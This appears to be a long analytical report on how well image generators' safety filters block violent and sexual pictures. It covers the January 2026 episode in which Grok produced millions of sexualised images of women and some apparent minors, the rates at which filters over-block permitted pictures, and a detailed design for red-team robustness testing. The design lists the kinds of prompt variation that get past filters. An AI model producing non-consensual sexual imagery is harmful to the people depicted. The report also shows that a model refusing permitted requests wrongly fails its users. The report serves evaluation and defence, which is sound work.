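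Both companies gain from the results they reported. OpenAI sells the generator and chose the prompts, policy and grader. A high success rate makes White Circle's software look more impressive, and a finding that new products are less safe attracts attention. Each also published numbers it could have left out. OpenAI reported that its filters missed one in eight violating images in thinking mode, and White Circle reported that people confirmed only 55% to 65% of the successes Gemini counted on the three main products.

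Outsiders can't check either result properly. OpenAI hasn't released its prompts or the pictures they produced. White Circle is also withholding its prompts, with good reason, because other people would use them, but it says it contacts the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI is therefore in the best position to resolve the disagreement. It could run White Circle's successful prompts on both Images 2.0 and Flare, with the same number of attempts, and have the pictures labeled by people who don't know which model made them. It should include prompts that the software found on each model, because prompts developed against Flare alone would work better on Flare.

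## Evidence from services in use and the cost of blocking more

OpenAI and White Circle both tested prompts designed to produce violating images, so neither test shows how often real users ask for such images. The number of violating images a service delivers depends on that demand as much as on the filter. If a filter misses 4% of violating images, a service that generates 1,000 a week delivers 40, while one that generates 10 million delivers 400,000.

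Live traffic also shows who makes these requests and whom the pictures depict, but outsiders rarely see it because services such as ChatGPT show their pictures only in private chats. Security specialists cited by the Brazilian news site Sampi say this makes it harder to count the intimate images ChatGPT produces. Grok was an exception in January 2026, because its account on the social network X posted its pictures publicly.

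### Counting Grok's pictures

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or giving them sexual poses. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI made Grok at the time, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million pictures from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. If the filter's miss rate and the mix of requests stayed the same, about 14 times as many violating images would get through.

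Estimates of the number of sexualised pictures Grok generated on X used different periods and definitions. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives counts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group that took a random sample of 20,000 pictures.

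| Estimate | Period | What counted | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures | – | 6,700 |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 3.0 million (65%) | 11,400 |

The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the pictures, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The article links to OpenAI's moderation service, which was probably the second model. That service flagged relatively few of the sexual, violent and self-harm pictures in UnsafeBench, so the Times is probably right to call its estimate conservative. CCDH, which also used AI to classify pictures, counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, a definition that would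 include an ordinary beach photograph. CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

CCDH's estimate for children is less certain, though even a small fraction of it would be a terrible failure. CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more, because if the AI wrongly put even 0.25% of the other pictures in this group, about half of the 101 would be mistakes. Checking all 101 by hand would remove that risk. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, restates the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,338 is a central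 estimate, not a minimum, and some pictures that met CCDH's definition might not meet a legal one.

The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics studied an earlier sample of about 20,000 pictures, from 25 December to 1 January. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) reports that 53% of them showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. In a later update, AI Forensics (2026) adds that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be male, and that simple requests were enough to produce such pictures.

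None of these percentages is a miss rate, because only xAI could count the violating pictures that Grok drew and then blocked.

### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January, X began limiting image generation to paying users. The standalone Grok app still let people make pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that this block applied to every user, but that X blocked generating such pictures only in places where they were illegal.

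The share of the account's pictures that showed minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. AI Forensics reasonably takes this as a sign of new safeguards. But X announced its editing block only on the 14th, so much of the fall must have had another cause, such as the paywall or an unannounced change. Verified users had made only 22% of the pictures before the paywall, and paying users may have asked for different things.

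Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement, the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own website and app were much less restricted. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes pictures made there as far more explicit than those on X. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) reports another AI Forensics study of about 2,000 conversations and image requests from 19 January, in which an "overwhelming majority" contained nudity, sexual activity or minimal attire.

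The best retest came from nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain, who gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives these counts:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised pictures produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

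The apparent improvement is weak evidence of a better filter. Even if nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. xAI didn't answer questions about what it had changed between the two rounds.

In 31 of the 45 first-round successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. Reuters doesn't report how many refused requests carried the same warning, so we can't tell whether the warning made any difference. Of the 24 requests that failed across both rounds, only seven produced a message that the request was inappropriate. The other 17 got no response, a generic error or pictures of different people, and some of these failures could have been technical faults rather than safety blocks.

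ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so blocking them is possible. But the test may overstate how reliably those products refuse, because the reporters often told the chatbot outright that the subject hadn't consented, which most people who misuse these tools presumably don't do. That same month, Sampi's reporter got ChatGPT to put people in swimwear, using the reporter's own photographs and AI-made characters.

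### A failed filter or a permissive policy

A picture that reaches the user counts as a filter failure only if the company's policy forbade it. Grok had a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, and The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* describes the earlier Grok 3 as placing almost no restrictions on images. But X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The January evidence may therefore reflect permissive rules as well as filter failures.

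| Pictures | Company's stated position | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised children on X | Forbidden | Safeguards failed or were missing |
| Adults edited into bikinis on X, before 14 January | No specific ban announced | The policy allowed them |
| The same requests after 14 January | Forbidden | The block mostly worked |
| Leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X, after 14 January | Unclear | The rule or its enforcement was narrow |
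| Bikini pictures in Grok's app | Outside the ban announced for X | The policy allowed them, at least in some places |

Reuters' results are hard to place in this table because xAI said it was blocking such pictures where they were illegal but didn't name the places, as Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) notes. A picture delivered to a reporter in London was a filter failure if Britain was one of those places, but otherwise Grok was doing what xAI allowed.

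The distinction affects the remedy, because better classifiers won't stop a picture they aren't set to block. It doesn't help the person depicted or settle whether the company broke the law. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, has used its formal powers to collect evidence from X. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), updated in October, lists the case as open, with no finding yet on illegal content.

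A filter on new pictures also doesn't remove old ones. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that Grok's platform still hosted explicit pictures in June. This could be because existing pictures were poorly removed, even if Grok had stopped producing more.

### When there is no filter

Other services have no filter at all. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) studied Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and build "Spaces", free web pages that run a model in the browser. In June the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of an output filter, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The few that had a filter usually used Stable Diffusion's, which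 did poorly in several of the earlier comparisons. Reading the code could miss a filter that runs elsewhere, such as in an external service that a Space calls.

Bouchaud and Semenzin then tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress that person, and seven of the nine complied.

Without filters, the bypass rate is the share of requests for which the generator draws something forbidden, so this result doesn't show that any filter is weak.

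Installing a mediocre filter where there is none can prevent far more violating images than improving a good one. Suppose a generator produces violating images for 800 of 1,000 forbidden requests. Without a filter, users receive all 800. An output filter with a mediocre 80% recall would cut that to 160. If a company already has a filter with 96% recall, raising recall to 98% would cut the number from 32 to 16.

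Unlike xAI, whose policy is permissive, Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent, but most of the Spaces had no means of enforcing that rule. Hugging Face could look for such Spaces automatically. AI Forensics' project web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate pictures. Labels alone won't identify them all, since *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han and colleagues, 2026) found that some harmless-looking open models showed unsafe behaviour only under systematic testing. The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which took effect in early December 2026, also covers systems without reasonable safeguards.

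Bouchaud and Semenzin also logged what people asked for by putting their own image-editing Spaces online for a week, without advertising them as sexual. Users received an error message instead of a picture. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A Google model classified them, and people checked some of the classifications.

- 73% were sexual, or about 790 requests. The rest were ordinary edits, such as removing a background.
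- Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Women were the targets in 95% of these cases.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person.

I doubt that 73% is a lower bound for such Spaces, though the researchers call it one because theirs weren't marketed as sexual. Someone who got an error message may have tried several new wordings, and each would count as a separate request. The researchers logged no account details, for good privacy reasons, so they can't tell how many people made the requests. If they removed duplicates by comparing only the text, they could also have deleted many ordinary requests, because people tend to use the same few words when they want a background removed. The study shows substantial demand for these pictures, but its percentages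 shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT, where people who expect a refusal may not bother to ask.

### Why most blocked pictures may be permitted

The share of requests that are forbidden also determines how many of a filter's blocks are mistakes. In September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio*. If nearly all were permissible, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly blocked about 30 million a week.

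Let π be the share of images that are violating, r the filter's recall and f its false positive rate. The share of blocked images that are actually permitted is

f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + rπ)

The table applies this to a million images, with a recall of 96% (about what OpenAI reported for its whole stack in April) and an assumed false positive rate of 1%.

| Violating share | Violating images blocked | Permitted images blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
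|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 96 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 960 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,600 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 10% | 96,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 73% | 700,800 | 2,700 | 0.4% |

If one image in 1,000 is violating, ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes, even though the filter classifies 99% of all images correctly. If 73% of images were violating, very few of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes. A company that mostly serves ordinary users therefore blocks more images by mistake for each violation it catches.

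Suppose a company lowers its filter's threshold, and recall rises from 96% to 98% while the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%. If one image in 1,000 is violating, the filter would catch 20 more violations per million images and wrongly block 9,990 more permitted ones, or about 500 for each extra violation caught. A company might accept that to stop sexual images of children. It would be a bad choice for violence if the 500 were mostly war-film posters and the extra violation was a slightly bloodier one.

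The mistakes are also more common with some pictures than others. ShieldGemma 2, for example, had a high false positive rate on sensitive but permitted pictures. Even if the average is 1%, the rate could be much higher for people who design swimwear or teach anatomy.

### How much developers over-block

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no false positive rate, but its March 2025 card for GPT-4o image generation includes a measure of over-blocking. OpenAI tested the prompt and output filters alone, then with the chat model also able to refuse. It reported the share of results that didn't violate its policy ("safe results") and the share of permitted requests that the system didn't refuse ("correct compliance"). Each cell in the table shows the change when the chat model could also refuse.

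| Source of the test requests | Safe results | Correct compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the red teamers' requests, the extra layer cut unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals more than doubled, from 5.9% to 14.4%. Many of the permitted requests were probably close to the boundary of what is allowed, because red teamers look for difficult cases.

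The drawback and the benefit were both much smaller, at 0.3 percentage points each, on the set of requests OpenAI intended to represent production traffic. But about 7% of that set's results were unsafe even with the filters on. That rate is implausibly high for everyday use, so the set probably contained far more sensitive requests than usual.

OpenAI also gave separate figures for erotic content. On 364 examples from human red teamers, adding chat refusals raised the share of safe results from 0.971 to 0.979, a difference of about three examples, but lowered correct compliance from 0.912 to 0.884. Without chat refusals, the filters already blocked almost 9% of the permitted requests in this category.

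OpenAI later loosened some of its restrictions. It told Sampi in January 2026 that it had recently updated its system to deal with excessive blocking, such as of pictures showing breastfeeding or adults in swimwear in non-sexual settings. Sam Altman, its chief executive, attributed the change in its guidelines to users' complaints about overly strict enforcement. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user also complains that Google's image filter rejects ordinary fashion and swimwear pictures. Such complaints show that over-blocking happens but not how often, just as a viral prompt that beats a filter doesn't show how often the filter fails.

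Swimwear is particularly hard to filter because a picture of a woman in a bikini can be a holiday advertisement or an edit made to humiliate a colleague. The two pictures may look alike, and neither shows whether the woman consented. An output filter that sees only the picture will then block both or allow both, depending on its threshold.

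## What a convincing robustness test would contain

OpenAI could truthfully call its filters robust after its September test, and White Circle could truthfully deny it after its own, because "robust" has no agreed meaning. To be testable, a claim has to be specific enough that some results would contradict it. Here is an example for violence:

> In this version of the generator, as ChatGPT serves it in standard mode, the safety stack misses fewer than 1% of photorealistic pictures of graphic violence, averaged over requests for war, crime, accident and horror scenes in ten languages. It blocks fewer than 10% of permitted pictures that resemble them. Both figures hold with 95% confidence, under a policy written before the test. A skilled tester who has 2,500 attempts and learns from refusals will usually fail to find a family of prompts on which the stack does much worse.

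A robustness test has to state the moderation setting because developers who use OpenAI's generators directly can choose between two levels, and Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the lower one as much more permissive. Without the setting, a claim about "GPT-Image-2" would be ambiguous even if every test was run on the same day. The test also has to specify the category of content, since a good result on sexual content can hide a bad one on violence. It has to give the number of attempts because a user who keeps trying can get a prohibited picture past a filter with a low miss rate.

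The policy has to be fixed before the test because anyone who can adjust the rules after seeing the results can reclassify a picture the filter missed as permitted. Kharlapenko and colleagues revised their judging criteria during small pilot runs and then froze them, though they still made minor adjustments for the harder products. That is reasonable in research on a new method, but even minor adjustments would be hard to defend in a test of a company's safety claim.

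### What to vary

The test needs a grid, with kinds of violent scene along one side and kinds of prompt variation along the other.

| What changes | Example, starting from the war-film poster |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same scene in other words |
| Language | The same request in Amharic |
| Style | A painting instead of a photograph |
| Setting | A crowded market instead of an empty square |
| Framing | A news picture or a history textbook instead of a film |
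| Images supplied | A photograph to edit, or a mention of one that isn't there |
| Conversation | A scene that the user builds up over several messages |

Four kinds of scene and seven kinds of variation make 28 combinations. Each combination contains many possible families, such as accident scenes requested in Khmer. The tester should write a long list of families and draw from it at random, because a result on hand-picked families is weak evidence about the average. Every picture also needs its own label, because some variations change the correct verdict.

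The tester should keep whole families of prompts secret from the developer. If the tester holds back only half of each family, a filter trained on 25 paraphrases of a request will probably catch the other 25 too. It would then score well on prompts it hadn't seen, but the test wouldn't measure how well it handles new kinds of prompt.

Each forbidden request should be paired with a similar permitted one, such as a battle scene with bandages instead of open wounds, to measure over-blocking where it is most likely. The 10,000 harmless prompts that Jin and colleagues took from real users measure the false positive rate on ordinary requests, which a company also needs to know. Even a filter that blocked none of 10,000 harmless pictures could still have a false positive rate of 0.03%, or 1.2 million mistakes a week at OpenAI's volume.

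During the main test, the filters should record their verdicts without blocking anything, so the tester can score each layer alone and then both together, as OpenAI did in April. If the output filter also reads the user's request, the tester should repeat each check without the request to see whether the prompt's story changed the verdict.

The live product may sometimes skip a check, which could explain the photo-restoration failure, but recording the filter's verdicts can't reveal this. The tester should also send a few hundred of the prompts through ordinary accounts with blocking switched on, and check whether the images delivered match the recorded verdicts.

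### A plan with numbers

A tester who draws 60 families, writes 50 prompts for each and runs every prompt five times will have 3,000 prompts and 15,000 images. If one image in five is violating, a rate close to the 22% in OpenAI's April test, there will be 3,000 violating images, or about 50 per family. The violence prompts might need an extra run or two, because most of those in OpenAI's September test produced pictures that counted as safe.

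If the stack catches all 3,000, the upper limit on its miss rate depends on how strongly results within a family tend to agree. The table gives the effective number of trials, calculated from the design effect, and the upper limit, calculated from the beta-binomial model.

| Correlation within families | Effective number of trials | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
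| 0.1 | 508 | 0.29% |
| 0.3 | 191 | 0.64% |
| 0.5 | 118 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

The result supports the claim of fewer than 1% if the correlation is 0.3, but narrowly fails to if it is 0.5. The tester therefore has to estimate the correlation beforehand, for instance from an older version that sometimes failed. The tester should also choose the statistical method in advance, because another method, dividing 3 by the 191 effective trials, would give a limit of 1.6%, and the same data would no longer support the claim.

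ChatGPT would have failed this test in April if its filters did no better on violence than on everything else, because a miss rate of 3.9% would mean about 117 misses.

The tester also wants to know whether any one family is much worse than the rest. Suppose the ordinary miss rate is 1%. A family at that rate will have 4 or more misses in 50 about once in 630 tests, which sounds rare, but among 60 families it would produce a false alarm 9% of the time. Requiring 5 misses cuts that to about 1%. The cost is lower sensitivity:

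| True miss rate in one family | Chance of at least 5 misses in 50 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 13% | 80% |
| 20% | 98% |

This plan can therefore reliably detect only a jump from 1% to about 13% or more. It would usually miss a family in which the filter does five times worse than normal, at 5%. Detecting such a family as reliably would take about 250 violating images from it instead of 50.

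Spreading the same 3,000 violating images over 120 families, with 25 in each, would lower the overall limit from 0.64% to 0.40% (again with a correlation of 0.3), but it would raise the smallest detectable jump from 13% to about 21%. The better choice depends on whether the tester worries more about the average or about one bad family. Viral prompts like the one in May make one bad family seem the greater worry.

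### How much people have to label

An automatic judge can sort the 15,000 images, but people have to look for violating images that both the stack and the judge missed. The judge would label about 12,000 images as permitted. If the stack blocked the other 3,000 but 1% of the permitted images were in fact violating and it passed them all, the reported miss rate would be zero, while the true rate would be 120 in 3,120, or 3.8%.

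The miss rate stays below 1% only if no more than about 30 of the 12,000 images (0.25%) are hidden violations. To show this using the rule of three, people would have to label 1,200 of these images, drawn at random, and find no violations. If they found one, they would need to label about 1,900 in total.

People should also check every picture that the judge calls violating and the stack let through, since each one counts as a miss. Checking another 400 of the pictures that the stack blocked would give an estimate of how many of the 3,000 supposed violations were genuine. If 80% were, the estimate would be accurate to about four percentage points. People should label the permitted twins too. If the stack blocked 80 of 1,000, its false positive rate would be between about 6% and 10%, before allowing for related prompts.

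That comes to 2,600 images plus any misses. If three people label each image, they will produce 7,800 labels, which is about 43 hours of work at 20 seconds per label. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images for their whole project, so this plan is bigger, but a company that makes billions of pictures a week could easily carry it out.

People will disagree about what counts as violence however carefully the tester writes the policy. The tester can report the miss rate twice, first counting only the images that all three labellers call violating, then adding those that only two do. Readers should know if the claim holds only under the narrower count.

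### Giving a skilled tester a budget

After the fixed prompts, a tester should try to break the filter, using earlier results to choose each new prompt. The budget could be 2,500 image requests, the number Kharlapenko and colleagues allowed their search software. The tester should also say whether the company's usual limits and account suspensions applied, since an attack that gets an account banned after 20 requests is less useful to most people.

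A systematic failure is a better measure of a tester's success than a single violating image getting through, because a filter with a 1% miss rate would be expected to pass 25 of 2,500 violating images. The tester describes a family of prompts, and someone else writes new prompts from that description. The tester succeeds if at least 5 of 50 violating images generated from the new prompts get through.

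Since a whole campaign counts as one trial, a developer needs several teams working separately. If they all fail, the limit on the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed is still high:

| Campaigns, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit on the next team's chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

Thirty campaigns would be expensive to run with human testers but feasible with software. The developer should also give the teams a copy of the product with a planted weakness, without telling them which copy has it. If the output filter in that copy does not check watercolours and most of the teams never notice, their failure to break the real product is very weak evidence that it is robust.

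### What a pass would leave unproved

A product could pass all of this and still fail the following week. Testers can only draw prompt families from a list someone has already written, and a list written in April 2026 might well have left out prompts where the user forgot to attach a photograph. New features also add new kinds of prompt, as animation did in November.

The list itself could also include a few families on which the stack fails completely. If these made up 4.9% of the list, a random sample of 60 families would miss all of them about one time in 20.

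A pass also wouldn't reveal how many violating images people actually receive, or whether the company's policy permits pictures that do serious harm.

### Testing a fix

A proper test of OpenAI's photo-restoration fix would have started by freezing the fixed version, because results from a filter that changes every day don't apply to any one version. The tester would then have written new prompts without learning how the fix works.

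The tester needs four sets: the known prompt, new variants from its family, prompts from related families and the old test set. For the photo-restoration case, a related family might be requests that refer to another kind of missing attachment.

| Known prompt | New variants | Related families | Old test set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Get through as often as before | Get through as often as before | No change | The fix blocks only the known prompt |
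| Blocked | Mostly blocked | Get through as often as before | No change | The fix covers the family but not the underlying weakness |
| Blocked | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | No change | The fix addresses the underlying weakness |
| Blocked | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Many more permitted pictures blocked | The fix works largely by over-blocking |

The comparison requires a count from before the fix, so the company should keep the old version available to the tester.

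Showing that a fix works on one family takes far fewer images than the main plan. If the filter catches all of 59 new violating images from the family, the tester can be 95% confident that the family's miss rate is below 5%. Here the images can count as separate trials because the claim concerns only that family, provided the tester makes each image from a new prompt drawn at random from the family's description.

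The tester should also run the violating pictures saved from before the fix through the old and new output filters. If the new prompt variants never produce a picture but the new output filter still passes the saved ones, the company has changed only the prompt filter.

Saved pictures also help catch regressions, because the old and new filters are run on the same images. Suppose the new filter misses 12 violating pictures that the old one caught, and catches 2 that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. But the total miss rate on 3,000 pictures would rise by only a third of a percentage point, which could easily look like noise.

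### Who could run the test

An outside tester with an ordinary account can't measure the miss rate. The developer can, but has an interest in finding a low one. Ideally, an outside group would measure it, with access to the developer's records for every filter layer.

To be independent, the group needs more than access. It should choose the families, keep the prompts and hire the people who label the pictures. The two sides should agree before the test that the group will publish the results whatever they are. The group can publish counts for each family without publishing prompts that other people could use. Kharlapenko and colleagues, who also withhold their prompts, plan to release the code and the judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury.

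The people who label the pictures also need protection. Most of the 7,800 labels in the plan would be for pictures that the judge classified as permitted or that testers designed to be permitted, but at least 1,200 would be for apparent violations. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that OpenAI's guidance for developers includes recommendations on protecting people who review sensitive material. Calculating the sample size beforehand also protects labelers, because it keeps them from having to view, for example, 3,000 violent pictures when 400 would be enough.

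Labellers should be free to skip a picture, but the tester has to count the skips because they can bias the result, just as an automatic judge's refusals can.

### Images that testers may not make

The plan can't be used for sexual images of children, because a tester who succeeded would have created illegal material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, explains in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers in Britain could commit an offence even by producing such images inadvertently. Runway, which makes video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models "to the extent legally permissible".

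The problem extends to some images of adults. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies face legal barriers or significant legal risk if they test whether a model can produce extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. A test for sexual violence, which appeared in Mindgard's pictures, could face the same problem.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this by letting the Secretary of State create a legal defence for authorised people who test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defence can apply to offences involving abuse images, extreme pornography and the creation of fake intimate images of adults. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government can attach conditions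 to an authorisation, charge fees and suspend it, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The government doesn't appear to have made any by early December, so testers in Britain apparently can't rely on the defence yet.

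Until they can, they have to test parts of the problem separately. They can check whether a filter recognises children in ordinary photographs and nudity in pictures of adults. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that some products detect abuse images by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. If each part catches 95% of what it should, and their errors are unrelated, the combination will catch about 90%. It will do much worse on pictures where the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, and separate tests wouldn't show this.

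François and colleagues propose closed test servers as a better solution. A trusted body, such as the Internet Watch Foundation or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, would keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back error rates for each kind of image without handling the images. This would greatly improve testing of the output filter, but authorised testers would still need to test the prompt filter and find out which requests lead a generator to produce such images.

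### What developers should publish

François and colleagues want developers to report these error rates in model cards, the short documents that most AI developers already publish about a model's performance and limits. They wrote in April 2026 that child-safety classifiers almost entirely lacked such documentation, so companies that bought one couldn't tell how often it missed AI-generated abuse images, or whether it worked equally well for different skin tones. Two products, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, dominate the market for detecting new abuse images, and OpenAI recommends both to developers in *Build with child safety in mind*.

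OpenAI released its own classifier for abuse images on 16 November, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and OpenAI now lists a model card for it. The classifier is free to organisations that OpenAI has vetted. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives several results:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
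| It would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool and find about as many abusive ones | Improvement in precision, with recall about the same as before |
| Reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision, for high scores only |
| It detected 90% of the cases involving drawings or animations in a test by the company SafetyKit | Recall, for one kind of image |

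The first result would help reviewers, who would look at about half as many images to find the same amount of abuse. But it doesn't include the old tool's recall, which the new tool only matches, so if the old tool missed 40% of abusive images, the new one does too. Only the last result is a recall figure, and it covers drawings and animations, not photorealistic pictures. OpenAI's comparison with its old tool used images that people had uploaded, which may be quite different from generated ones.

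A common format for model cards would make such gaps easier to see, and François and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act is making similar transparency a legal requirement. But a developer could complete every field of a card using results from a weak test, such as one based on a list of prompts it had used for years. An image generator's card should therefore also state who chose the prompts, which families of prompts the developer hadn't seen, how many attempts the testers had, and how many permitted look-alikes the filter blocked.

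British regulation may soon make the quality of these tests more important. Ofcom's new measures would require certain online services to use automated tools to find previously unknown abuse images, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. If Parliament approves them, the measures should take effect from early 2027. Ofcom also plans to consult on directing some services to use specific technologies that it considers effective. To judge effectiveness, it will need miss rates for each kind of image, including generated ones. Precision wouldn't be enough, because a tool that flagged only the ten most obvious abuse images on a service could have perfect precision and still miss all the others.
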